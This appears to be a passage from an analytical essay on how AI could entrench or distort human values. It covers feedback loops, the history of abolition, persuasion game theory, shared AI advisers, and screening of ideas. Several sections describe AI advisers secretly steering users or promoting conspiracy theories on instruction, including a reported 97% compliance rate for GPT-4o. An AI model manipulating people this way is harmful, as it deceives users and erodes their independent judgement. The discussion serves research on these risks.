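For this to be even 50%, p must be below about one in 1.4 billion. The methods in *AGI and Lock-in*, such as consulting a stored original, are meant to catch such errors before they accumulate. But AIs that compete with one another may be too rushed to check every change. Competition would then speed up the drift in values that Hanson thinks it prevents.

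Christiano once suggested another way the distribution of values might stabilize. If machines serve their owners faithfully and most income comes from investments, people who hold a given set of values can expect to keep their share of the world's wealth. Tomasik replies that actual shares would still vary a lot, because some investments fail, and revolutions and wars redistribute property. Values can also affect who loses wealth. Germany's losses in the Second World War, for example, were partly a result of the regime's terrible values. That supports Alerus, but only for a world in which states still fight each other.

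Biological evolution might also undo any attempt to make a society's values permanent. In *Could a ‘permanent global totalitarian state’ ever be permanent?*, an evolutionary psychologist argues that people better at resisting a regime would leave more descendants, while the rulers' own heirs would come to want different things. If an AI ruled and its goals never changed, its subjects would eventually find a way around it, and if its goals did change, the regime wouldn't be permanent. One reply is that animals' bodies have controlled cells that multiply at the body's expense for hundreds of millions of years. Another is that a regime could improve its technology much faster than people evolve. Even if the psychologist is right, the correction could take thousands of generations.

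### When AI follows values that it also changes

Suppose a society's AI sincerely tries to give people whatever they want at the time. Everything the AI builds or teaches will also affect what they want next. A writer on LessWrong compares this to fixing a weathervane to the front of a self-driving car and programming the car to drive in whatever direction the vane points. People's values can change this way without anyone intending it, whereas Alerus's AI would have changed them on purpose to make them easier to satisfy.

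Suppose that when people's values move by one unit, the AI's response moves them by a further r units, the response to that moves them by r², and so on. The total change is

1 + r + r² + … = 1 / (1 − r).

The loop doubles the original change if r is 0.5 and multiplies it by ten if r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the change grows without limit. Nobody knows what r would be, and a real society's values might instead swing back and forth, as fashions do, or wander unpredictably.

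Technology that makes values easy to alter would presumably increase r. Persuasive AI could do this without physically intervening in anyone's brain. Drugs, implants and genetic engineering could also alter the inherited part of human values, which has so far changed very little.

In the worst case, people approve of every step after thinking it over, yet end up with values that the people at the start would have rejected completely. Each generation judges the next step by values that have already changed, so people never notice the problem by reflecting. The writer put the chance of something like this at roughly 50%, again without data.

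One commenter objected that a superintelligent AI would foresee the problem and could at least cure some diseases, stop people from building another AI like it, and switch itself off. The commenter also argued that people confuse their ultimate values with the means to them, and that new facts should change only the means, so the AI could lock in the ultimate values at the start. The writer replied that people can't clearly separate the two, and that an AI serving outdated wishes would be like a company still making what was in style fifty years ago.

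An AI that can predict how a society's values will drift still needs a reason to side with the people who would object to the change rather than those who will approve of it. Its designers would have to give it that reason without making the mistakes in today's values permanent.

### Why Britain turned against slavery

The end of slavery gives some idea of how much the correction of harmful values depends on competition. If slavery ended because it had stopped being profitable, a society that can absorb the losses from its mistakes should expect less moral progress. The historian Eric Williams argued in 1944 that Britain gave up slavery as its Caribbean sugar colonies declined and industrial capitalists no longer needed them.

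Later work has given the campaigners more credit. Seymour Drescher argued in 1977 that the slave trade was still thriving when Parliament banned it in 1807. In the 1830s, the government paid slave owners £20 million, about 40% of its annual spending, to free the people they held. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated that the campaign against the Atlantic slave trade cost Britain about 1.8% of its national income each year for sixty years. A country following only its economic interests would be unlikely to have spent so much.

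The campaign might easily not have happened when it did. Christopher Leslie Brown argues that many Britons had disliked slavery without doing anything about it, and that organised opposition grew out of the American Revolution, which made people anxious about their country's moral standing. Pressure for abolition also came from enslaved people. Tens of thousands rebelled in Jamaica in 1831–32, and the Slavery Abolition Act followed in 1833.

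Power then helped spread abolition. Britain had the navy to pressure other countries, and the northern American states had more people and industry than the South, where slavery was still profitable. But no rival forced Britain to begin. Britain's choice is the best evidence that people can give up a harmful practice that is still profitable, though if Brown is right, it would be unwise to count on people doing so.

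A campaign could still work in a society that didn't need to compete, and owners who were already rich might give way more easily. But campaigners and rebels also need some power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and states have served human interests only because they needed people to take part, and that they will have less reason to do so as AI replaces people. The Jamaican rebels could refuse to cut sugar cane, but that threat would have been much weaker if machines had been cutting it.

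### How communism lost its believers

Comparison with richer countries contributed a lot more to the end of Soviet communism. The Communist Party's 1961 programme promised that the Soviet Union would overtake the United States in output per person within the decade, but it never did. Boris Yeltsin, then a member of the Soviet parliament, visited an ordinary supermarket near Houston in 1989 and later wrote that its full shelves made him despair for the Soviet people. As Caplan argues, such contrasts made even party members lose faith.

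Seeing the West did not always make people less satisfied with their own regime. Most East Germans could watch West German television, but those around Dresden couldn't receive it. Holger Kern and Jens Hainmueller compared the two groups using surveys from the late 1980s and found that viewers of Western television were more satisfied with the East German regime, perhaps because the programs made life there less dull. Comparison with the West may have mattered more to officials who had to explain why the economy was failing than to people who watched for entertainment.

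This kind of correction works only if bad values make people poorer and they can compare their society with a better-off one. Strong AI could remove the first condition even if many separate countries remained. If machines could run a planned economy well, its shops would be full, and a visitor could see the problem only by noticing that its people weren't free. Comparison could still reveal that, but only to people who already cared about freedom.

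### What changed East Germans' minds

Reunification in 1990 very quickly put East Germans, who had lived in a communist state, under the institutions of a capitalist one. Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln (2007) used surveys from 1997 and 2002 that asked whether the state or private individuals should provide for people who were old, ill or out of work. East Germans, especially older ones, were much more likely than West Germans to favour the state. The gap was closing at a rate that would bring the average East German's view into line with the average West German's in about 20 to 40 years.

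Wanting a larger state is partly a policy opinion and not a harmful value, but the study helps show how such attitudes change. About a third of the convergence came from older people dying and younger ones growing up, and the rest came from people changing their minds. Nobody had to win them over in debate, because they lived under different institutions, with new jobs, schools and newspapers.

Those institutions came from outside, after the East German state had failed. People in a secure society with a single system would have no other system to join, and if they also stopped ageing, no new generation would replace them. If East Germans had changed their minds at the same rate but never died, the change would have taken roughly 30 to 60 years instead of 20 to 40.

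## Features of a society that make harmful persuasion easier or harder

Five features of a society probably affect how easily somebody could argue it into harmful values. One is how many independent centres of power it has. East Germans, for example, changed their minds partly because they had another system to join. Each feature also affects how easily good arguments can persuade a society, so making it harder to mislead may also make it harder to improve.

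| Feature | Harmful persuasion is harder if | Effect on good arguments | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centres of power | There are many, and they think independently | Reform can start in more places, but more places can refuse it | History |
| Control of information | Rivals can check each other's claims | Sound claims survive checking, but not censorship | Theory, a laboratory experiment, history |
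| AI advisers | People use several with different flaws | A good argument spreads more slowly | Theory, simulations, mixed usage data |
| Children and new minds | Their upbringing or training varies | Some never hear the good argument | Surveys in Germany and China |
| Commitments | People can undo them | People can also undo good reforms | Mostly argument |

### Independent centres of power

Suppose a harmful idea has a 30% chance of taking over any one government. Under a world government, that is also the chance that it takes over the world. With five governments that decide independently, the chance that it takes over all of them is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%, but the chance that it takes over at least one is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%.

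Dividing power among several countries makes it unlikely that all of them will adopt terrible values at once, but likely that at least one will. If that country can hurt only its own people, the others can take in refugees and show that life can be better. If it has weapons that could destroy the world, even one such country may be too dangerous.

The same applies to good ideas. Opponents of the slave trade needed one powerful country to take up their cause, and Britain then put pressure on others. If a world government had rejected them, they would have had no other government to persuade.

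The weak point in the example is its assumption that the governments make mistakes independently. Five governments whose leaders went to the same universities and consult the same AI may all make the same mistake, in which case the risk is closer to 30% than to 0.2%. Hanson's complaint that only a few world cultures remain is a reason to worry about this even though there are nearly 200 countries.

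Christiano doubts that the choice between dictatorship and democracy matters as much here as people assume. He thinks totalitarian governments account for only a small part of the risk that people will make a poor view permanent. A majority can also vote to make its mistakes permanent, and he isn't sure that a global democracy would be any safer.

### Who controls information

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, the prosecutor got 60 of 100 defendants convicted, though only 30 were guilty, because he alone chose which tests to run. Suppose the judge also hears from a defence lawyer who wants acquittals, can order any test, and must report the full results.

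Of the 60 people the prosecutor has incriminated, 30 are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict them all. The defence can order a test that proves one of them guilty. That leaves 29 guilty people among the other 59, slightly under 50%, so the judge acquits all 59. The prosecutor can respond by clearing one innocent person, which leaves 29 guilty people among 58, and the judge convicts all 58. One side or the other always gains by revealing a little more until no doubt is left, and the judge then convicts only the 30 guilty people.

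Ravindran and Cui (2020), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, found that most conflicts between persuaders with directly opposed interests end with everything revealed. Wu and Ye found some experimental support in a laboratory study, *Competition in Persuasion*, where two persuaders who took turns revealed more in total than one persuader did alone.

But competition can leave people knowing less. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) gives the example of two firms that each sell a drug with a 20% chance of working well for any given customer. Half of customers buy whichever drug looks better. The other half buy it only if they think it is more than 50% likely to work well for them. Each firm can either publish a test that shows customers whether its drug will work for them, or say nothing. The table gives the percentage of all customers who buy a firm's drug.

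| | Rival says nothing | Rival publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Firm says nothing | 25% | 40% |
| Firm publishes | 20% | 34% |

Each firm sells more by publishing nothing, whatever its rival does, so neither publishes and customers learn nothing. If the firms colluded to maximize their joint sales, both would publish, and customers would be better off.

The outcome changes if each firm can also test its rival's drug. Each would then gain by revealing how the other's drug performs, and customers could learn everything. Gentzkow and Kamenica prove a general version of this. Suppose that, whatever the others reveal, each persuader alone can bring about any more informative result that all of them could produce together. Competition then never leaves listeners with less information than collusion would, whatever the persuaders want. Without this condition, which Gentzkow and Kamenica call Blackwell-connectedness,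 competition always leaves listeners with less for some combination of persuaders' aims. In a companion paper, *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (2016), they found that competition tends to reveal more when any persuader can run any test.

A society needs critics who can investigate what they criticize, not just many voices. Critics of a government need access to its records, and critics of an AI company probably need access to its models.

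The theorem also assumes that listeners can take in everything without effort, and that nobody can drown out a rival with useless messages. Both assumptions fit AI persuaders poorly, since they seem to win largely by making more claims than a person could check. The theorem further assumes that persuaders act at the same time. If they take turns, each may keep quiet for fear of provoking the others to reveal something worse. Finally, the theorem is about information, so it may not apply to disputes over values. The defence lawyer can order a test of whether a man was at the scene of a crime, but there is no such test of whether suffering matters more than happiness.

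### One AI adviser or several

People may soon get much of their information through AI advisers, some of which will have their own aims. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) shows that several such advisers can sometimes serve a user about as well as one that fully shares the user's goals. The main condition is that the user's goals are close to some weighted average of the advisers' goals. Suppose Alice is choosing a car and cares equally about price and safety. One AI secretly steers her toward the cheapest car, and another steers her toward the safest. Her goals are halfway between theirs, so competition between them can lead her to the car she would have chosen with perfect advice.

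With many different AI advisers, some average of their goals is more likely to match a user's, but not if they are all biased in the same direction. If every AI company trains its models to keep people talking, no average of the models' goals will match those of a user who would be better off ending the conversation.

*Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (2020) gives an even more hopeful result for a listener who can choose among persuaders but deals with only one. If the persuaders are even slightly unsure of each other's aims, the listener gets the full benefit of their information. Competition can't help someone who has a single misaligned adviser, the case studied in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (2026).

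A shared adviser can also mislead people even if it has no goals of its own. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models a group of people who consult one AI that learns from what they tell it. Suppose Ann tells the AI that she suspects a certain food is harmful. The AI gives her suspicion some weight and passes it on to Ben, who becomes a little more suspicious and tells the AI so. When Ann next asks, the AI seems to confirm her view. She takes this as independent evidence, although it partly reflects her own earlier opinion.

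Let n be the number of users, a the weight the AI gives each user's view, and b the weight each user gives the AI's view, where a weight of 1 means treating the other's view as being as trustworthy as one's own. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group will never settle on the truth, however much new evidence its members gather, if

n × a × b > 1.

With 100 users, weights slightly above 0.1 are enough. If the product is below 1, the group reaches the truth in the end.

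An AI with a billion users won't necessarily mislead them, because it may give each person's view less weight as the number of users grows. If it gives each of n users a weight of 1/n, the condition becomes b > 1, so the group goes wrong only if people trust the AI more than they trust themselves. Giving everyone a private AI that learns only from them would also make n equal to 1, so the loop would need far more trust to keep going. The loop could still happen, though, and Qiu and colleagues warn that personalized AI may just replace one big echo chamber with many small ones.

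In one set of simulations, 100 copies of a small language model played people who held views on a controversial topic, such as whether population decline is good for the young. Another copy played a trusted authority that summed up everyone's views and reported them back. On all four topics tested, the group ended up near one extreme. But the simulated people received no new evidence and were told how much to trust the authority, so real people might well behave differently.

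The evidence from real users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analysed a year of conversations from about 167,000 people who used OpenAI's models through another website, and measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in their messages. Variety fell over the year among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The trend turned downward after each of the three model updates they could examine. When they tracked heavy users individually, all six measures fell after updates, but only two fell by a statistically significant amount.

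The researchers call this evidence preliminary and don't know why the drops occurred. People could also write about a narrower range of concepts without coming to agree about them. The feedback loop is a plausible danger, but nobody has yet shown that it is changing what people value.

A shared adviser also has advantages. A company could correct an error for all its users overnight, and a good argument could reach everybody within days, though the same speed would make a harmful argument hard to stop.

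### Whether an adviser can protect its user

AI can talk people out of false beliefs as well as into them. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) followed up a 2024 finding that conversations with an AI substantially reduce belief in conspiracy theories. In two experiments with 2,193 Americans, they changed one feature of the conversation at a time to find out why these conversations work. In the larger experiment, people began about 80% confident in a conspiracy theory they had chosen.

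| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary version | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI's replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| People told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Removing the evidence and reasoning was the only change that clearly weakened the effect, although the experiment could have missed differences of up to about half the effect's size. In the other experiment, a single tailored message had most of the effect of a whole conversation. The AI also changed the minds of people who distrusted AI, though somewhat less.

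An adviser that works by supplying facts should have more trouble when few facts are available. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested this in the days after the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk. Conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories about each event by about 7 points more than conversations on an unrelated topic. After the attempt on Trump, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, the AI relied less on evidence and more on urging people not to jump to conclusions.

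It is less clear how well this protects people from the next conspiracy theory. Two months after discussing the attack on Trump with the AI, people had about half the odds of believing that the truth about another attempt on his life would stay hidden from most people. But a month after the Kirk conversations, Costello and colleagues found no effect on beliefs about a new mass shooting, and only a small reduction in conspiracy beliefs in general.

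Whether an AI adviser protects people or misleads them depends heavily on its instructions. Costello and colleagues found that AI could promote conspiracy theories as well as it could refute them. When they told it to use only accurate arguments, its ability to promote the theories fell by roughly two-thirds, while its ability to refute them barely changed. The AI promoting the theories still raised belief in them by 4.6 points, since a persuader can mislead people by choosing which true statements to make. The instruction also offers no protection if someone using AI to persuade people leaves it out.

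In disputes about values, an adviser has fewer facts to offer. A hostile persuader should be weakened by this too, but the adviser loses its main advantage, the ability to show that the persuader is wrong. Dai's objection to asking an AI for counterarguments applies here. If the user can't tell a good moral argument from a bad one, the adviser becomes another persuader, and the user may believe whichever AI is more eloquent.

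The commenter who put the risk from AI persuasion at about 1 in 1,000 suggested a more modest role for the adviser. It could warn its user that an argument looks one-sided, or that a different letter would have convinced them of the opposite, and ask whether they still want to read it. Dai replied that an AI could say this about any argument, in which case the warning would not help users identify the harmful ones.

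A useful AI adviser would need to be much better at recognizing sound arguments than at making unsound ones convincing. Training could easily produce the opposite. If developers reward an AI when philosophers like its arguments, they train it to make arguments philosophers like, even when they are unsound. Developers could penalize it for convincing people of provably false claims, but most moral claims can't be proved or disproved, and nobody knows whether this training would also stop it from convincing people of moral claims that are wrong.

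### How children and new minds are formed

Children are easier to influence than adults, and each generation's values become the starting point for the next. The new politics textbooks in China won over a median of 8% of the students who would not otherwise have held a given view. If schools did that in every generation, and parents passed the view on perfectly, just over half of a population that began with nobody holding it would hold it after nine generations:

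1 − 0.92⁹ ≈ 53%.

Parents don't pass on their views perfectly, and few governments have kept the same curriculum for over two centuries. But a government that did could persuade a society to adopt harmful values without brilliant teachers.

Variety in upbringing limits this kind of influence. If children have different schools, tutors and religions, a persuader who controls one of these reaches only some children, and the others may later argue with them. The drawback is that some families will teach their children values that nearly everybody else rejects, which a single good curriculum might have prevented. But the effects of Nazi schooling suggest that a single bad curriculum is the bigger danger, at least until people are much surer which values are right.

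The same issue is more serious for new AI minds, because a company can make millions of copies of one model. Costello and colleagues found that the standard version of GPT-4o, when instructed to, tried to promote conspiracy theories in about 97% of conversations, as did a version whose safeguards they had removed. The newer GPT-5.2 nearly always refused. So developers can build an AI that resists orders to mislead people, but they decide whether to do so, and their decision affects every copy. If one company trained most of the world's AIs, whoever controlled that training would have more influence over new minds than any education ministry has had over children.

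### Whether people can undo their commitments

Suppose that in any given year, a society has a 1% chance of adopting a certain harmful value if it doesn't hold it, and a 4% chance of dropping it if it does. Over the long run, it will hold that value about a fifth of the time:

1% / (1% + 4%) = 20%.

If a society makes a harmful value permanent whenever it adopts one, it will eventually hold that value all the time. Being able to undo commitments therefore helps a great deal, even if it makes people no harder to persuade. But it also makes good reforms easier to reverse. A constitutional ban on slavery, for example, is useful partly because it is hard to repeal.

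Dai expects some people to ask AI to freeze their values because it would win them admiration from their group, and others to follow so as not to lose standing. The same commenter replied that the views groups admire keep changing, so someone who had frozen their values would later lose status. That gives a calculating person a good reason not to do it, but Dai's point was that most people don't think that far ahead.

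Rivalry can also encourage permanent commitments. *The Commitment Races problem* argues that agents who choose purely by consequences may want to commit themselves as early as possible, sometimes with disastrous results. For example, if two drivers are heading for each other, the first to visibly lock the steering wheel forces the other to swerve, but if both lock their wheels at the same moment, they crash. Two governments that each programmed their AIs never to compromise on a point of doctrine could end up in the same position.

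Christiano would restrict some kinds of binding commitment that AI might make possible, even for people who want to make them. He accepts that this is paternalistic, and has suggested that restrictions of this general kind could be temporary, with people relaxing them once they had shown they could reason well enough.

Such limits would need an agreed way to tell a dangerous commitment from a useful one, because peace treaties and bills of rights are binding commitments too. They would also need a way to check what people had told their AIs to do, and almost universal enforcement, since anyone left out could still make their values permanent. None of this exists yet, and whoever enforced the limits would have a lot of power over everyone else.

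### Agreements against manipulation

Christiano also suggests that people could promise not to manipulate one another while they work out what they want. If a whole society can't agree to this, smaller communities could make this promise among themselves. He thinks people may want to do so fairly early if they increasingly suspect that somebody is bending the rules to gain power.

A society that wanted to prohibit manipulation would first have to define it. A rule against lying is fairly clear, but it would still let persuaders mislead people with selected true statements. A rule against trying to change people's minds would forbid honest argument. Dai said in 2021 that in a sane civilization many people would already be studying how to write and enforce agreements against manipulation, and that approximately nobody was. Enforcement would be hard even with a good definition, because an honest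 message and a manipulative one can have identical wording.

Christiano also suggests that rivals separate and think on their own, possibly for a very long time. This stops them from manipulating each other, but also from learning from each other. Coming back together may also be hard, since each will wonder whether the other has used the time to plan an attack. They could share records of how they reached their conclusions, but they would need a way to prove that the records were genuine and complete. Without one, small groups whose members trust each other might reason well but be unable to convince anyone else of what they learned.

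### Screening ideas before people consider them

People need a way to tell good ideas from traps without considering either. In *Balancing exploration and resistance to memetic threats after AGI*, Neyman proposes letting an AI simulate a person who hears a new argument, and examining how the simulated person comes to be convinced. Researchers already try to tell from a neural network's internal workings whether it scored well by doing the job or by cheating. Similarly, they might learn to tell whether a person was convinced by following an argument that seemed sound or because the idea set off some flaw in the brain. If the simulated person was convinced for bad reasons, the AI would flag the argument before any real person heard it.

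This check would require accurate simulations of human minds and a much better understanding of how brains form beliefs. Someone would also have to choose many examples of people being convinced for good reasons. The check might still miss the arguments that worry Dai most, because even a careful listener would find them sound. And a simulation detailed enough to be persuaded by a harmful argument might be a person, in which case the test would have harmed them.

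Even an imperfect filter could help. In the earlier example, 1 value system in 1,000 was good and 1 in 2,000 was a trap, so somebody who met them at random had a 67% chance of meeting a good one first. On average, it took about 670 candidates to meet one or the other. Suppose a filter blocks 90% of the traps but also half of the good systems. Of all the candidates, 1 in 2,000 is now a good system that gets through, and 1 in 20,000 is a trap that gets through. The chance of meeting a good one first rises to

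(1/2,000) ÷ (1/2,000 + 1/20,000) ≈ 91%,

and the average search lengthens to about 1,800 candidates.

The filter would also let people explore for longer. Without it, someone who examined 5,000 candidates would have a 99% chance of meeting a good system and a 92% chance of meeting a trap. With it, they would have to examine 10,000 for the same chance of meeting a good system, but their chance of meeting a trap would be 39%. The longer search may not matter much if machines do the screening. A 39% risk is within Neyman's limit of one half, but the risk would pass that limit after about 14,000 candidates. A filter this good only postpones the problem for a society that intends to keep exploring for a billion years.

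The filter helps only because it blocks a larger share of traps than of good systems. A filter that blocked 90% of both would leave the odds at 67% and make the search ten times as long. The good systems it blocks would probably be the strangest ones, because they look most suspicious, and some of those may be the most valuable. The case against slavery, for example, might once have looked strange and suspicious to a slave owner. A 2026 podcast episode from Forethought raises a similar concern, that rejecting moral conclusions because they seem weird could make mediocre values permanent.

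A deliberate persuader would be harder to stop than these figures suggest. If one trap in ten gets past the filter, someone with a copy of the filter could test traps against it and would find one that works after ten attempts, on average.

### Proofs that reveal nothing else

Neyman, crediting MacAskill, also suggests that people might learn something about a value system without being exposed to it. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. For example, Alice can prove to Bob, who is colour-blind, that two balls are different colours. Bob holds them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them to her again. She tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and would have about a one in a million chance of being right 20 times in a row. After 20 correct answers, Bob is convinced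 that the colours differ but doesn't know what they are.

In Neyman's version, Alice and Bob agree that a good value system should have a certain property, and Alice proves that hers has it. Bob never sees the value system, so it can't persuade him before he has the proof.

Cryptographers can already construct such proofs for precise mathematical statements. But nobody knows how to write down a value system, and a property such as "respects everyone's interests", precisely enough to prove anything about them. People would also have to agree on which properties make a value system good, which is much of what they were trying to find out. A trap could have every property on a short list and still be terrible in some way the list didn't cover. Even after accepting the proof, Bob would have to consider the value system in order to adopt it.

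### Running many reflections at once

Neyman also credits MacAskill with the idea of trying many plans for reflection, since any one may fail. Humanity could run 100 promising designs, each in a different part of the universe. If each has an independent 10% chance of reaching good values, at least one will almost certainly succeed, and about ten probably will. Neyman suggests that these ten could then trade with the 90 that had fallen into traps, and might get 90% of what they wanted across the whole universe if the groups wanted different enough things.

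This needs space travel and some way to keep the regions from influencing each other before they have finished, because a trap in one could spread to the rest. It also depends on the designs failing for different reasons. If all 100 relied on the same AI, a single flaw could ruin them all. The regions would then have to trade under contracts that both sides could trust, without anybody being converted during the negotiations. The followers of some traps, like other fanatics, would probably refuse to trade.
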